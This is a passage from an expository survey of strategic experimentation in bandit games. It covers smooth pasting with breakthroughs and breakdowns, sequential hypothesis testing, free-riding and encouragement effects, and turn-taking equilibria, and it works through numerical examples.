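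Inconclusive breakdowns are harder to analyse. Players who were very optimistic may still want to continue after a failure, so the value of an experiment depends on what they would do after each later failure. Keller and Rady prove that there is still a single efficient cutoff, and they find an upper bound on it but no closed formula. Suppose a good machine fails at rate 0.2 and a bad one at rate 1, each failure costs 1.5, and the safe machine again costs 1. A plan to quit at the first failure is worth starting at beliefs above 0.30 for one learner and above 0.19 for five players. The true cutoffs are lower, because players can do better when they need not quit at the first failure.

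Here players may abandon a good machine after an unlucky run of failures. When they do, the belief usually jumps from above the cutoff to below it. With breakthroughs or Brownian news, players always stop exactly at the cutoff.

### Why the value is smooth in one case and has a kink in the other

Smooth pasting helps determine the cutoff with breakthroughs, but it fails with breakdowns. Keller and Rady attribute the difference to the direction in which the belief moves when no news arrives.

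Suppose a planner's belief is just below the cutoff, where everyone uses the safe arm, and one player briefly tries the risky arm. With breakthroughs, silence would leave the belief in the stopping region, where v is flat, so v would not change. The trial's only benefit comes from the chance of a success, which could lift the belief far above the cutoff. This benefit rises with p and equals the shared cost c(p)/N at the cutoff, so the silence term must be zero there. Because that term is proportional to v′, the slope of v is also zero at the cutoff, and v has no kink.

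With breakdowns, the same brief trial would bring no benefit. If none occurred, the planner would become slightly more optimistic, but not enough to continue, and a breakdown would push the belief deeper into the stopping region. The benefit is therefore zero everywhere below the cutoff, but at the cutoff it has to cover a positive cost, so it must jump up there. The breakdown term changes continuously with p, so the jump must come from the slope of v.

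In the conclusive example, the lone learner's expected cost has a kink at the cutoff belief of 1/3. Above 1/3 it is 1.5(1 − p), which falls by 1.5 per unit of p, and below 1/3 it is constant at 1. At the cutoff, the belief rises during silence at the rate 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the expected cost falls at the rate 2/9 × 1.5 = 1/3. This benefit exactly offsets the risky machine's higher expected current cost, which is 4/3 compared with 1 for the safe machine. Without the kink, there would be no benefit to offset the difference. Imposing smooth pasting on the breakdown problem would therefore give the myopic cutoff of 1/2, the only belief at which the two machines have the same expected current cost.

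With breakdowns, continuity alone determines the cutoff. If the lone learner experimented at beliefs as low as 0.25, the expected cost at 0.25 would be 1.125, more than the cost of the safe machine. If the learner refused to start below 0.4, the expected cost would be 0.9 just above 0.4 and jump to 1 just below it. The expected costs on the two sides of the cutoff are equal only when the cutoff is 1/3. With breakthroughs, continuity does not determine the best cutoff. A learner who starts just above any cutoff reaches it almost immediately unless a success arrives, so the expected payoff near the cutoff approaches s wherever the cutoff is set.

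Brownian news also makes the value function v smooth at the belief where the learner stops. Suppose v had an upward kink there. Over a short time dt, a rise in the belief would bring a gain proportional to √dt and a fall would bring no loss, while the payoff lost by waiting would be proportional only to dt. The learner should therefore continue as long as there is a kink. The same argument applies when jumps accompany the Brownian news.

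A stopping boundary is *regular* if a process that starts on it enters the stopping region immediately. De Angelis and Peskir (2018), in *Global $C^1$ Regularity of the Value Function in Optimal Stopping Problems*, prove for a broad class of processes that the value function is smooth at a regular boundary if the payoff from stopping is smooth there, without assuming that the boundary itself is smooth. The boundary is regular with breakthroughs, because the belief drifts into the stopping region while no news arrives, and irregular with breakdowns, because the belief then drifts away from that region. In discrete time no process can enter the stopping region immediately, so *Phasetype distributions, autoregressive processes and overshoot* (2010) uses continuity instead of smoothness to find the best threshold for a class of discrete-time processes.

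Bad news does not always produce a kink. Keller and Rady mention a model by Décamps and Mariotti in which firms wait to invest while a public signal may bring conclusive bad news. The firms stop learning once they are optimistic enough to invest. They become more optimistic while no bad news arrives, so their beliefs move towards the stopping point and smooth pasting holds.

### Testing two hypotheses

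Statisticians met this contrast earlier, in a problem that goes back to Abraham Wald. An observer has to decide which of two hypotheses is true, and incurs a penalty for each unit of time spent observing and another for a wrong decision. Albert Shiryaev recast the problem as choosing when to stop observing as the belief changes. Souganidis, Xu and Zariphopoulou (2026) describe his solution in *The microstructure of information through mean field learning interaction*. The observer continues while the belief is between a lower and an upper bound, and accepts one hypothesis at the lower bound and the other at the upper bound.

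In the bandit problem, the player stops learning only when her belief that the risky arm is good falls to a lower bound. An optimistic player keeps learning because the risky arm is already the better choice, so she gives up no payoff to learn from it. In Wald's problem, observation has a cost at every belief, so the observer stops once she is nearly sure of either answer.

Keller and Rady report that the first smooth-pasting conditions appeared in a 1958 paper by Mikhalevich on testing the drift of a Brownian motion. A Brownian belief can reach either bound continuously, and the value is smooth at both. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* (2015) proves that the value is still smooth at both in a version of the problem where the bounds change over time.

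With a Poisson process, the value function behaves differently at the two stopping bounds. *Sequential Testing Problems for Poisson Processes* (Peskir and Shiryaev, 2000) studies an observer who counts events to learn whether they come at a high or a low rate. The probability π of the high rate falls steadily between events and jumps up at each one. It therefore reaches the lower bound gradually, and the value function is smooth there. Just below the upper bound, π moves away from the bound between events and can cross it only by jumping, so the value function is continuous there but has a kink. In the bandit problem, breakthroughs correspond to the lower bound and breakdowns to the upper one.

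In one of their examples, events come at rate 1 or rate 5, observation costs 1 per unit of time, and either mistake costs 2. The observer stops when π, the probability that the rate is high, falls to about 0.22 or reaches about 0.70. An observer who starts at 1/2 and sees no event accepts the low rate after about 0.3 units of time. If the first event comes within slightly less than 0.2 units, it lifts π past the upper bound and the observer accepts the high rate immediately. A later first event lifts π only to between about 0.6 and 0.7, because π has fallen further by then, and the observer continues.

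Sometimes it is best not to observe at all. Peskir and Shiryaev prove that observation is worthwhile only if the difference between the two rates exceeds 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the costs of the two mistakes. For an observer who is indifferent between the hypotheses, a moment's observation reduces the expected cost of a mistake at a rate of ab/(a + b) times the difference between the two rates. The condition holds when this reduction exceeds the cost of observing, which is 1 per unit of time. In the example the reduction is 4. With rates of 1 and 1.8 it would be 0.8, so the observer should decide immediately.

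Souganidis and colleagues extend the Brownian version to a very large population. The information in each person's signal depends on how many others have already stopped and what they decided, as when early buyers of a new product leave reviews for later ones. They prove that an equilibrium exists and that it is approximately an equilibrium for a large but finite group.

### Studying an arm without using it

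In the standard bandit problem, players get news about the risky arm only if somebody uses it. But an investor can research a company without buying its shares, so Lizzeri and colleagues separate using a project from learning about it. Their agent has one unit of investment and one unit of attention, and must give at least a fraction α of the attention to the project in use. Setting α = 1 gives the standard problem, while α = 0 lets the agent study either project regardless of which one is in use. News about a project is conclusive and comes only from attention, since the agent does not observe payoffs along the way.

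With a safe project that pays R_L and a risky one that pays R_H if it is good and nothing otherwise, the agent uses the risky project at beliefs above

[r + λ(1 − α)]·R_L / [(r + λ)·R_H − λα·R_L],

where λ is the rate of good or bad news, whichever is faster. With the numbers of the conclusive examples (R_L = 1, R_H = 2, r = λ = 1), the cutoff is 1/3 for α = 1, 3/7 for α = 1/2 and 1/2 for α = 0. As study becomes easier to separate from use, the agent has less reason to accept a low current payoff for the sake of information. When the separation is complete, the cutoff is the myopic one.

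Below this cutoff, the agent now uses the safe project but continues to study the risky one with the remaining attention. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that for any α below 1, however close to 1, the agent ends up using the better project. This rules out permanent mistakes such as abandoning a good arm, which the lone learner does with 50 per cent probability when news comes as conclusive breakthroughs.

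The direction of the news still affects how much this freedom is worth. At a belief of 1/3, where the standard learner is indifferent between the arms, an agent with α = 0 can stay with the safe project and wait for news. If the news is good, the agent switches when it arrives, and this option is worth 1/6 of the safe payoff. If the news is bad, the agent waits until the absence of news raises the belief to 1/2 and then switches while still uncertain, so the option is worth only 1/12 of the safe payoff. In both cases the option is worth little to very patient agents, who lose little by experimenting in the usual way, and to very impatient ones, who care little about information.

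Separating study from use also changes which project to study when both are uncertain. In the standard problem, each arm has a score, the *Gittins index*, that depends only on that arm, and the best policy is to use the arm with the highest score. When study and use are separate, no such score determines what to study, because information is useful only if it could change which project the agent uses, and that depends on both projects. A project can even become less attractive to study when it is more likely to be good. If the agent is already using it, only bad news would make the agent switch, and bad news is now less likely.

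## Free-riding and encouragement when news is continuous

For the earlier Brownian arm, with m₁ = 2, m₀ = 0 and s = r = ρ = 1, a lone learner stops at a belief of 1/3, and a planner with five players stops at about 0.19. Bolton and Harris studied how players use such an arm when each decides independently.

### One player's cost and the group's benefit

When all news is Brownian, the informational benefit of an experiment has a single term:

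b(p, v) = (ρ/2r)·p²(1 − p)²·v″(p).

The planner sets this benefit against one player's share of the cost, c(p)/N. An individual sets it against the whole of c(p), as in the player's equation

v(p) = s + L·b(p, v) + max over k of k·[b(p, v) − c(p)],

where L is the number of *other* players on the risky arm and k is the player's own use of it.

At a belief of 0.25, a player who experiments on the example's arm gives up 0.5 in expected current payoff. If the group follows the planner's policy, the news from that experiment is worth about 0.103 to each player and about 0.52 to all five together. The planner continues because the total exceeds 0.5, but a player who acts alone stops because their own share is less than 0.5.

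### Other players' experiments, now and later

The player's equation implies a simple rule. A player who experiments must have b ≥ c, which makes v at least s + L·c(p). A player who watches must have b ≤ c, which makes v at most s + L·c(p). The best choice is therefore to experiment when

v(p) > s + L·c(p)

and to watch when v(p) is lower.

Other players' experiments affect this rule in two ways. Their current experiments raise L, and with it the value a player needs before it is worth joining in, so they are substitutes for the player's own. Experiments that the others will carry out later raise v, the player's prospects, which makes the rule easier to satisfy. In this sense, future experiments are complements to the player's own. Bolton and Harris describe the resulting motive to experiment as a wish to get the others' information sooner.

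Hörner and Skrzypacz separate the two effects by asking how one player would respond if all the others behaved like lone learners. They work through the case of bad news, but the question has an equally clear answer for the Brownian arm. Suppose that four players experiment above 1/3 and stop below it. The fifth player's best response is then as follows:

| Belief | The other four | The fifth player |
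|---|---|---|
| below 0.27 | safe arm | safe arm |
| 0.27 to 0.33 | safe arm | risky arm |
| 0.33 to 0.48 | risky arm | safe arm |
| above 0.48 | risky arm | risky arm |

Between 0.33 and 0.48 the fifth player free-rides, because the other four are already experimenting. Just below 1/3 the others have stopped, but a small rise in the belief would make all four resume. Brownian news is about as likely to move the belief up as down, so even a short trial has a good chance of restarting them. A lone learner would be indifferent at 1/3, so the prospect of the other four experimenting is enough to make the fifth player experiment just below it. Whether jumps offer the same prospect depends on their direction and on whether a single jump is conclusive.

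This pattern is not an equilibrium, since the other four would not want to keep to the lone learner's policy either.

### The equilibrium in which all players behave alike

Bolton and Harris prove that the game has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, nobody experiments below a lower cutoff, everybody experiments full-time above an upper one, and all players split their time across the arms in between. Hörner and colleagues find the same structure when good news can also arrive in jumps.

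Players divide their time only if they are indifferent, so in the middle region b must equal c. Substituting this into the player's equation gives the share of time that each player spends on the risky arm:

k(p) = [v(p) − s] / [(N − 1)·c(p)].

The condition b = c also determines the curvature of v. In the example, if q is the lower cutoff and ℓ the log-odds, it leads to

v(p) = 1 − 2[ℓ(p) − ℓ(q)] + 2(p − q)/[q(1 − q)].

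This function equals the safe payoff at q and has no kink there. The upper cutoff is the belief at which k reaches 1. Above that cutoff, v has the same form as the planner's value, but with a smaller constant. The level and slope of v must match at the upper cutoff, which determines both cutoffs. As Hörner and Skrzypacz note, the equilibrium has no closed form, so one has to find the cutoffs numerically.

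For the example, the solutions are:

| Number of players | Efficient cutoff | Lower cutoff in equilibrium | Upper cutoff in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.452 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.307 | 0.480 |
| very many | near 0 | near 0.298 | near 0.5 |

The encouragement effect is the fall in the lower cutoff from 0.333, and most of it comes from the first few additional players. Going from five players to an unlimited number lowers this cutoff by only another 0.01, while the efficient cutoff falls almost to zero. Meanwhile, the upper cutoff rises towards the myopic cutoff of 0.5. Bolton and Harris prove more generally that, as the group grows, the time each player spends on the risky arm shrinks to zero at any belief below the myopic cutoff.

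The lower cutoff also makes the encouragement effect look larger than it is. With five players, the amount of risky-arm use at each belief, measured in full-time players, is:

| Belief | Lone learner | Five players in equilibrium | Planner with five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.32 | 0 | less than 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.06 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.35 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 | 5 |
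| 0.50 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

At a belief of 0.32, where a lone learner would have stopped, the five players still experiment, but together they spend less than one per cent of one player's time on it. At beliefs from 1/3 to about 0.44, they together produce less news than a lone learner would. Each is still better off than the lone learner because each does only a small part of the experimenting. At a belief of 0.40, a lone learner's expected payoff is 1.025, while that of a player in the group is 1.056.

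Close to the lower cutoff, experimentation slows so much that it never quite ends. If δ is the distance between the belief and the cutoff, each player's share of time on the risky arm is roughly proportional to δ², and the variance of the belief per unit of time is about

[N/(N − 1)]·r·δ².

The typical movement of the belief is therefore proportional to its distance from the cutoff, so the belief can get arbitrarily close to the cutoff without reaching it in finite time. Although the players spread their experimentation over an unlimited period, their total time on the risky arm is finite.

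### Stopping too early and going too slowly

In the five-player example of Hörner and colleagues, the planner would have everybody experiment at beliefs between 0.27 and 0.40, but in equilibrium nobody does. Between 0.40 and 0.53, the players experiment only part-time. Hörner and colleagues call this a double inefficiency.

Nearly all the news in that example comes from jumps, so jumps must also account for most of the drop from the lone learner's cutoff of 0.45 to the group's 0.40. The cutoffs are in the same order for the purely Brownian arm, but the gap between the group and the lone learner is smaller.

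An early stop makes mistakes more common. From a starting belief of 1/2, the chance that players abandon a good arm is:

| | Lone learner | Five players in equilibrium | Planner with five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hörner and colleagues' example | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| Purely Brownian arm | 50% | 44% | 23% |

Low intensity delays the discovery of a good arm, which lowers impatient players' payoffs, but it does not add to these mistakes. Hörner and colleagues give a formula for the players' payoff when all of them experiment full-time down to any chosen cutoff, and it can be used to separate the loss from stopping too early from the loss from experimenting too slowly. On the Brownian arm, at a belief of 0.40, the planner's policy is worth 0.134 more to each player than the safe arm. If the five players experimented full-time but stopped at the equilibrium cutoff of 0.307, the gain would fall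 to 0.095. In equilibrium it is 0.056. At this belief, stopping too early and experimenting too slowly each reduce a player's gain by about 0.039.

Players might do better than the symmetric equilibrium, for instance by taking turns so that somebody is always experimenting full-time. When Hörner and Skrzypacz wrote their survey in 2016, it was an open question whether the Brownian game with discounting has any such asymmetric Markov equilibrium. If players can condition on past behaviour as well as the belief, the threat that everyone will stop experimenting can make the efficient policy an equilibrium.

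### What changes when players are patient without limit

Impatience affects both free-riding and encouragement, and removing it is one way to see how much. Bolton and Harris did this for Brownian news in a second paper in 2000. *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, by Keller and Rady, extended the analysis to jumps, to mixtures of Brownian news and jumps, and to more than two states.

Without discounting, a player's total payoff is infinite under any strategy, so one needs another way to compare strategies. Keller and Rady let players minimise their total expected shortfall from

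f(p) = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·s,

the average payoff they could expect if they were about to learn the state. The total is finite only if the players learn the truth fast enough. The model therefore includes a free background signal, which produces as much news as one player who spends a fraction k₀ of the time on the risky arm. Restaurant guides play this part for diners, and published patents for research teams.

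A player who watches falls short of f(p) by f(p) − s per unit of time, and one who experiments falls short by a further c(p). News arrives at a rate proportional to k₀ + L + k. Since it no longer matters when the news comes, the player simply minimises the shortfall per unit of news,

[f(p) − s + k·c(p)] / (k₀ + L + k).

Experimenting lowers this ratio if

I(p) = [f(p) − s]/c(p)

is greater than k₀ + L. Keller and Rady, following Bolton and Harris, call I(p) the *incentive to experiment*. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player uses the safe arm if I(p) is at most k₀, uses the risky arm full-time if I(p) is at least k₀ + N − 1, and otherwise spends a fraction

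[I(p) − k₀]/(N − 1)

of the time on the risky arm.

This formula contains average payoffs but not ρ or the jump rates. Two arms with the same average payoffs therefore lead to the same behaviour at each belief, even if one produces a noisy stream and the other rare breakdowns. The news still determines how the belief moves, and so how long the players spend at each belief.

With the example's payoffs, I(p) = p/(1 − 2p). If k₀ is 0.2, the lower cutoff is 1/7 whether there is one player, five, or fifty. The presence of others does not make anyone experiment for longer, so the encouragement effect disappears. That effect works by bringing useful news sooner, which players who do not discount have no reason to want. The value function enters the player's equation only through its expected rate of change, which is proportional to the total flow of news, so dividing by that flow removes the value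 function from the decision. With discounting, a term in the current value remains after the division, so the prospect of future help can affect what a player does today.

Players still free-ride. At a belief of 0.40, where I(p) = 2, each of five players spends 45 per cent of the time on the risky arm, while each of ten players spends 20 per cent. Total experimentation therefore falls from the equivalent of 2.25 full-time players to 2. A planner who applied the same criterion to the average player would stop only when I(p) fell to k₀/N. With five players, that happens at a belief of about 0.04, far below the 1/7 at which the players themselves stop.

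The result does not extend to a group with no background signal. As the signal weakens, the lower cutoff approaches zero, which suggests that very patient players would never give up, but Keller and Rady show that the limiting strategy is not an equilibrium without the signal. If only a good arm produces successes and the arm is bad, the players reduce their experimentation so quickly that the belief falls only slowly towards zero, and the total shortfall becomes infinite.

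The simple formula also holds only in continuous time and when all players' arms have the same quality and produce the same kind of news. Keller and Rady further restrict players to strategies that vary smoothly with the belief, which excludes turn-taking. For two states and Brownian news, Bolton and Harris had described all the undiscounted Markov equilibria, including asymmetric ones.

### Exploring along an unknown path

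In the standard bandit game, the best possible discovery is that the risky arm is good, which limits the value of others' future help. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, removes this limit. Technologies lie along a line, and a Brownian path gives the quality of the technology at each point. Players know the path up to a common frontier. They split their time between exploring, which pushes the frontier forward but earns nothing, and using the best technology found so far, which earns the exponential of its quality.

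The players base their decisions on the gap between the best quality found and the quality at the frontier. A large gap discourages exploration because the path has to climb a long way before it yields an improvement. A planner would have everybody explore until the gap reaches a cutoff, which grows without limit as the group grows.

Li proves that encouragement occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this game, meaning that at least one player explores at gaps where a lone explorer would have stopped. No player free-rides at every gap, because a player who never explored would want to restart the search as soon as the others gave up. All the equilibria are still inefficient. In the symmetric one, players again divide their time and slow down as the gap widens. Li also constructs equilibria in which players take turns at unpromising gaps. These give a higher average payoff than the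 symmetric equilibrium, and with two players, no Markov perfect equilibrium gives a higher one.

The main novelty concerns large groups. Discoveries make further progress possible, so an additional player can raise everyone's ambitions as well as speed up the search. Li finds that encouragement can then outweigh free-riding, in the sense that the range of gaps at which everyone explores full-time grows without limit as the group approaches its largest permissible size. Two conditions are necessary. Let θ be twice the drift of the path divided by its variance σ² per unit of distance. The path must have θ > −1, which means that the expected payoff from a technology rises along the line. And the players must be patient enough that

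r < σ²θ² / [2(θ − ln(1 + θ))].

These conditions leave less room than the phrase "large groups" suggests. For payoffs to be finite, the number of players must stay below 2r/[σ²(1 + θ)]. Combining this with the condition on patience gives

N < θ² / [(1 + θ)(θ − ln(1 + θ))].

For a path without drift, the right-hand side approaches 2, so not even a team of two meets the condition. A team of ten meets it only if θ lies between −1 and about −0.96, where the expected payoff barely rises from one technology to the next. Outside this range, additional players eventually contribute nothing in the symmetric equilibrium. Each new player makes the others cut back, and everyone's payoff stays the same.

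Li acknowledges other limits of the model. Players can explore only at the frontier and cannot jump ahead or try a different direction. The exponential payoffs keep the mathematics manageable, and Li suspects that encouragement would not overcome free-riding if payoffs grew more slowly with quality.

### When those who stop change the news

When a player in the bandit game stops experimenting, the others lose a source of news, but their own experiments remain as informative as before. In the hypothesis-testing model of Souganidis and colleagues, the drift of each person's signal depends on the fractions of the population that have already chosen each answer, so the signal changes as others choose.

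In one example, traders learn about an asset from its price. As they liquidate their positions, the market thins and the price becomes less informative. The drift is zero under one hypothesis and β₀ − β₁F under the other, where F is the fraction of traders who have left, smoothed over time. The speed of learning depends on the square of the difference between the drifts. If β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, learning slows to 56 per cent of its original speed once half the traders have left, and to 25 per cent when almost all have. In another example, buyers' reviews shift both drifts by the same amount, so the speed of learning does not change, but the running cost of learning may rise as more people finish.

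The people in this model have no reason to encourage one another, because each is too small to affect the population and nobody who has stopped comes back. In equilibrium, everyone expects a certain pattern of stopping times and choices, and their optimal responses produce that same pattern. Souganidis and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists, even if people start with different beliefs. They do not prove that it is unique, and they suggest that this feedback between expectations and behavior may produce both equilibria with early stopping and equilibria with long experimentation.

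They also show that if N people follow the strategies computed for an infinite population, switching to another strategy can lower any one person's expected cost by at most C/√(N − 1), where the constant C does not depend on N. Quadrupling the number of people roughly halves this bound.

A trader who liquidates in the first example slows learning for everyone who remains but is not harmed by the slowdown, which gives some reason to expect traders to leave too early. Neither theorem compares the equilibrium with a planner's choice, so they do not show whether traders do leave too early or how much the group would gain if they stayed longer.

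## Good news that arrives in jumps

On a Brownian arm, a player has a reason to experiment just below the lone learner's cutoff, because doing so has a good chance of getting the others to experiment again. This motive disappears when only a good arm produces successes, as in the game of Keller and colleagues.

Encouragement requires that an experiment make the other players more likely to experiment later, and that their later experiments be useful to the player who ran the first one. With conclusive breakthroughs, the belief falls unless somebody succeeds, so only a success can make the others more likely to experiment. But a success proves that the arm is good, which leaves the successful player with nothing to learn from their experiments.

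In the earlier example of conclusive breakthroughs, a good arm produces successes worth 2 at rate 1, and the safe payoff and the discount rate are both 1. A success is worth the same to a player regardless of how many partners the player has. If everyone else has stopped, a player therefore stops at the lone learner's cutoff of 1/3. The group cannot stop earlier, because at any higher belief one player would gain by continuing alone.

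### The same total for any number of players

While no success arrives, each unit of experimentation lowers the log-odds by λ, the rate of success on a good arm. The amount of experimentation before the players give up is therefore

(1/λ)·[ln(odds at the start) − ln(odds at the stopping belief)].

In the example, a group of two or more that starts at a belief of 1/2 therefore does 0.69 units of experimentation in total, the same as a lone learner, and misses a good arm half the time. A planner would have a group of N do ln(N + 1) units, or 1.79 for a group of five. Keller and colleagues call the constant total "very strong evidence of the free-rider effect".

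### Dividing time

The game has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. As with Brownian news, the players divide their time between an upper and a lower cutoff, but the lower one is now the lone learner's, and the payoff has an explicit formula. In the example, a player's payoff at beliefs where the group divides its time is

v(p) = 3p − (1 − p)·ln[2p/(1 − p)].

At a belief of 0.40, each member of the group expects 0.027 more than the safe payoff, whether the group has two members or fifty. A player alone expects 0.025 more, so being in a group adds almost nothing at this belief. Each additional player makes the others cut back so much that total experimentation falls. Together, two players experiment 0.27 times as much as one player experimenting full-time, and five players only 0.17 times as much.

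The group can therefore be slower than one person. If five players start with a belief of 1/2 and no success arrives, their belief takes about 0.65 units of time to fall to 0.40, while a lone learner's takes 0.41. Their belief takes about seven units to reach 0.35, compared with 0.62 for the lone learner. It approaches 1/3 ever more slowly and never reaches it.

### Why simple cutoffs fail

Keller and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which each player uses the risky arm above a personal cutoff and the safe arm below it.

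Call the two players Ann and Ben. They cannot have the same cutoff, because just above it both would be experimenting for a payoff barely better than the safe one, and each would rather watch the other. Suppose instead that Ann has the lower cutoff. She then experiments alone over some range of beliefs while Ben takes the safe payoff and learns from her results, so his payoff is higher than hers.

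A player is willing to join one other experimenter only if the player's own payoff v is at least s + c(p). In the example, Ben's payoff reaches this level, 1.127, at a belief of 0.436, where Ann's payoff is only 1.055. Just above 0.436, Ben is willing to experiment whatever Ann does, and she would rather watch him. She therefore stops experimenting there, even though she experiments at some lower beliefs, which a cutoff strategy rules out.

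In a 2003 version of their paper, Keller and colleagues explain the swap by timing. Ann knows she will have to run the last, costly stretch of experimentation alone, so she is in no hurry to reach it. Ben looks forward to that stretch and is willing to experiment now to bring it closer.

### Taking turns

The simplest equilibrium in which each player always uses one arm full-time has a single swap:

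| Belief | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.458 | risky arm | risky arm |
| 0.436 to 0.458 | safe arm | risky arm |
| 0.333 to 0.436 | risky arm | safe arm |
| below 0.333 | safe arm | safe arm |

We can work out who experiments at each belief by starting at 1/3 and working upwards. Whoever experiments last has no later reward to wait for, so they stop where a lone learner would. The payoffs just above that belief then determine who is willing to experiment at slightly higher beliefs. The same method works for larger groups, where the number of experimenters falls step by step as the players become more pessimistic.

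Ann and Ben can also swap roles more often between 0.333 and the belief at which both experiment. As long as the number of swaps is finite, one of them is the last to experiment, and total experimentation stays at 0.69 units. But when they share the experimentation more equally, both are willing to experiment down to a lower belief, so they learn faster. The table compares the possibilities for two players. The gains are relative to the safe arm at a belief of 0.40, and the times are for players who start at 1/2 and have no success.

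| | Both experiment full-time above | Gain at 0.40 | Time until they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.456 | 0.027 each | unlimited |
| One swap | 0.458 | Ann 0.025, Ben 0.088 | 0.61 |
| Very frequent swaps | 0.449 | about 0.056 each | 0.59 |
| Planner | 0.250 | 0.083 each | 0.55 |

Turn-taking doubles the average gain at this belief, because one player is always experimenting, whereas the symmetric pair hardly experiments. Keller and colleagues prove that even the most unequal of these equilibria gives a higher average payoff than the symmetric one at every belief where the symmetric players divide their time.

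Not everyone is necessarily better off. With one swap, Ann's gain at a belief of 0.40 is slightly smaller than in the symmetric equilibrium. With frequent swaps, both players do better than in that equilibrium, except at beliefs very close to 1/3, where the last experimenter bears the whole cost of continuing.

The planner's pair finishes only slightly sooner than the pair that takes turns, but does 1.10 units of experimentation instead of 0.69.

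### Rounds without end

Total experimentation stays at the level a lone player would choose because some player has to be the last to experiment. Keller and colleagues avoid this by having the players take turns in ever shorter rounds, fitting infinitely many into a finite time, so that nobody has a last round.

Suppose Ann and Ben want to continue down to a belief of 2/7, which is below 1/3. Near 2/7, a player who experiments gives up 3/7 per unit of time and gains 2/7 from the chance of a success, a net loss of 1/7. A player who watches gains 2/7 and gives up nothing. An hour of experimenting is therefore worthwhile if half an hour of watching follows it. Ann will run a round if Ben then runs a round half as long. Ben will do so if Ann then runs a round a quarter as long as her first, and so on. All the rounds together last only twice as long as the first.

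The players need no explicit threats. If Ann skips her round, the belief stays where it is and Ben does not start until it has fallen far enough, so she only delays the rounds that would benefit her.

The closer the stopping belief is to the efficient cutoff, the more slowly the rounds shrink. Keller and colleagues prove that a group of any size can get as close to the efficient cutoff as it likes by taking turns this way. The total amount of experimentation is then almost efficient, but below a belief of 1/3 only one player experiments at a time. In the example, five players taking turns need 1.10 units of time to bring the belief from 1/3 to near 1/7, while a planner using all five at once would need 0.22.

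These equilibria depend on continuous time. If players can change arms only at fixed intervals, however short, each round lasts at least one interval and, if unsuccessful, lowers the log-odds by at least a fixed amount. Only finitely many rounds then fit between the lone learner's cutoff and the efficient one. Nobody is willing to run the last round, so the round before it becomes the last, and by the same reasoning none of them is run.

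Hörner and colleagues say the infinite-switching equilibria have no equivalent in discrete time. With conclusive breakthroughs, experimentation below the discrete-time version of the lone learner's cutoff is impossible even if players can respond to each other's past behaviour. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) excludes such equilibria from its model as a mathematical artefact. This seems right for any application, since a real player, such as an oil company, cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time, so the lone learner's total of 0.69 units is the more credible prediction.

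### Turn-taking in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested the conclusive-breakthrough game with groups of two and three people. In some groups, everyone's risky option had the same quality, so members could learn from each other. In the control groups, chance determined the quality of each member's risky option separately, so the others' results were useless. The comparison matters because people may explore too little even when alone, as an experiment by Hudja and Woods found.

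At the beliefs where the theory predicts free-riding, people experimented significantly less when they could learn from others. They also earned more, which suggests that they used what they saw others do. Compared with the control groups, they switched between the options much more often, used cutoffs less often, and spent more of the time with exactly one person experimenting.

This pattern resembles the turn-taking equilibria, but not the best equilibrium available when players can condition on past behaviour, in which everyone would act like a lone learner. The differences were clearer in pairs than in groups of three. Hoelzemann and Klein do not assume that anyone computed an equilibrium. Because all the turn-taking equilibria share these features, we cannot tell from the results which of them, if any, people were following.

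### When a success leaves something to learn

In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady let a bad arm produce successes too, so a success no longer proves that the arm is good. When one player's success brings others back to the risky arm, their experiments can still reveal that the success was a fluke, so their return has some value to that player.

Keller and Rady prove that encouragement then occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium, whereas Bolton and Harris showed it only for the symmetric equilibrium of the Brownian game.

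The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that everyone stops at the lone learner's cutoff. A lone learner is indifferent there between stopping and continuing, so a member of the group would be willing to stop only if a success were worth no more to them than to a lone learner. But everyone would experiment after a success, and a player who can learn from several experiments does strictly better than one who has only their own. A success would therefore be worth more to a group member, who would keep experimenting at the cutoff.

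The encouragement effect is small in the earlier example, where every success is worth 1.5 and successes arrive at rate 1 on a good arm and 0.2 on a bad one. A lone learner stops at a belief of 0.455, and a planner with five players stops at 0.270. Hörner and colleagues calculate that five players in the symmetric equilibrium stop at 0.450, so the encouragement effect covers less than 3 per cent of the distance from the lone learner's cutoff to the planner's. For players who start at 1/2, it lowers the chance of abandoning a good arm only from 83 to 82 per cent.

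The effect is so small because a single success nearly settles whether the arm is good. After a success at 0.455, a lone learner's prospects are worth 0.273 more than the safe arm, and a group member's are worth about 0.290 more. Nearly all of that value comes from using an arm that is probably good. The other four players add only about 0.017 by revealing mistakes sooner, which raises the value of an experiment at 0.455 from 0.154, just enough to cover its cost, to about 0.164. At 0.450, the value and cost are both 0.160, and the player stops.

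Hörner and colleagues report a much larger drop, from 0.45 to 0.40, with a weak Brownian stream added, but the two figures appear to come from different payoffs. The 0.40 fits a good arm that pays 1.6 per unit of time, for which a lone learner would stop at about 0.41, not 0.45. With either payoff, the encouragement effect is less than 0.01.

Free-riding is still the much stronger force in this example. The five players start dividing their time at a belief of 0.571, just below the myopic cutoff of 0.583, and slow down so much near 0.450 that they never reach it. Unlike in the conclusive case, however, an additional player raises everyone's payoff at all beliefs where the group uses the risky arm, and the stopping belief falls as the group grows.

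### Turns that help everybody

Cutoff strategies also fail to form an equilibrium when breakthroughs are inconclusive. The player with the lowest cutoff would always want to switch to the safe arm for a while at the second-lowest cutoff, where another player starts to experiment.

Keller and Rady construct equilibria in which all players behave alike when they are optimistic and take turns when they are pessimistic. Experimentation stops at a lower belief in these equilibria than in the symmetric one, and the average payoff is higher at every belief where anyone experiments. If the turns are short enough, every player, including the one who goes last, is better off than in the symmetric equilibrium at all those beliefs. With conclusive news this was impossible close to the stopping belief, but here turn-taking extends experimentation to beliefs at which the symmetric group would already have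 stopped.

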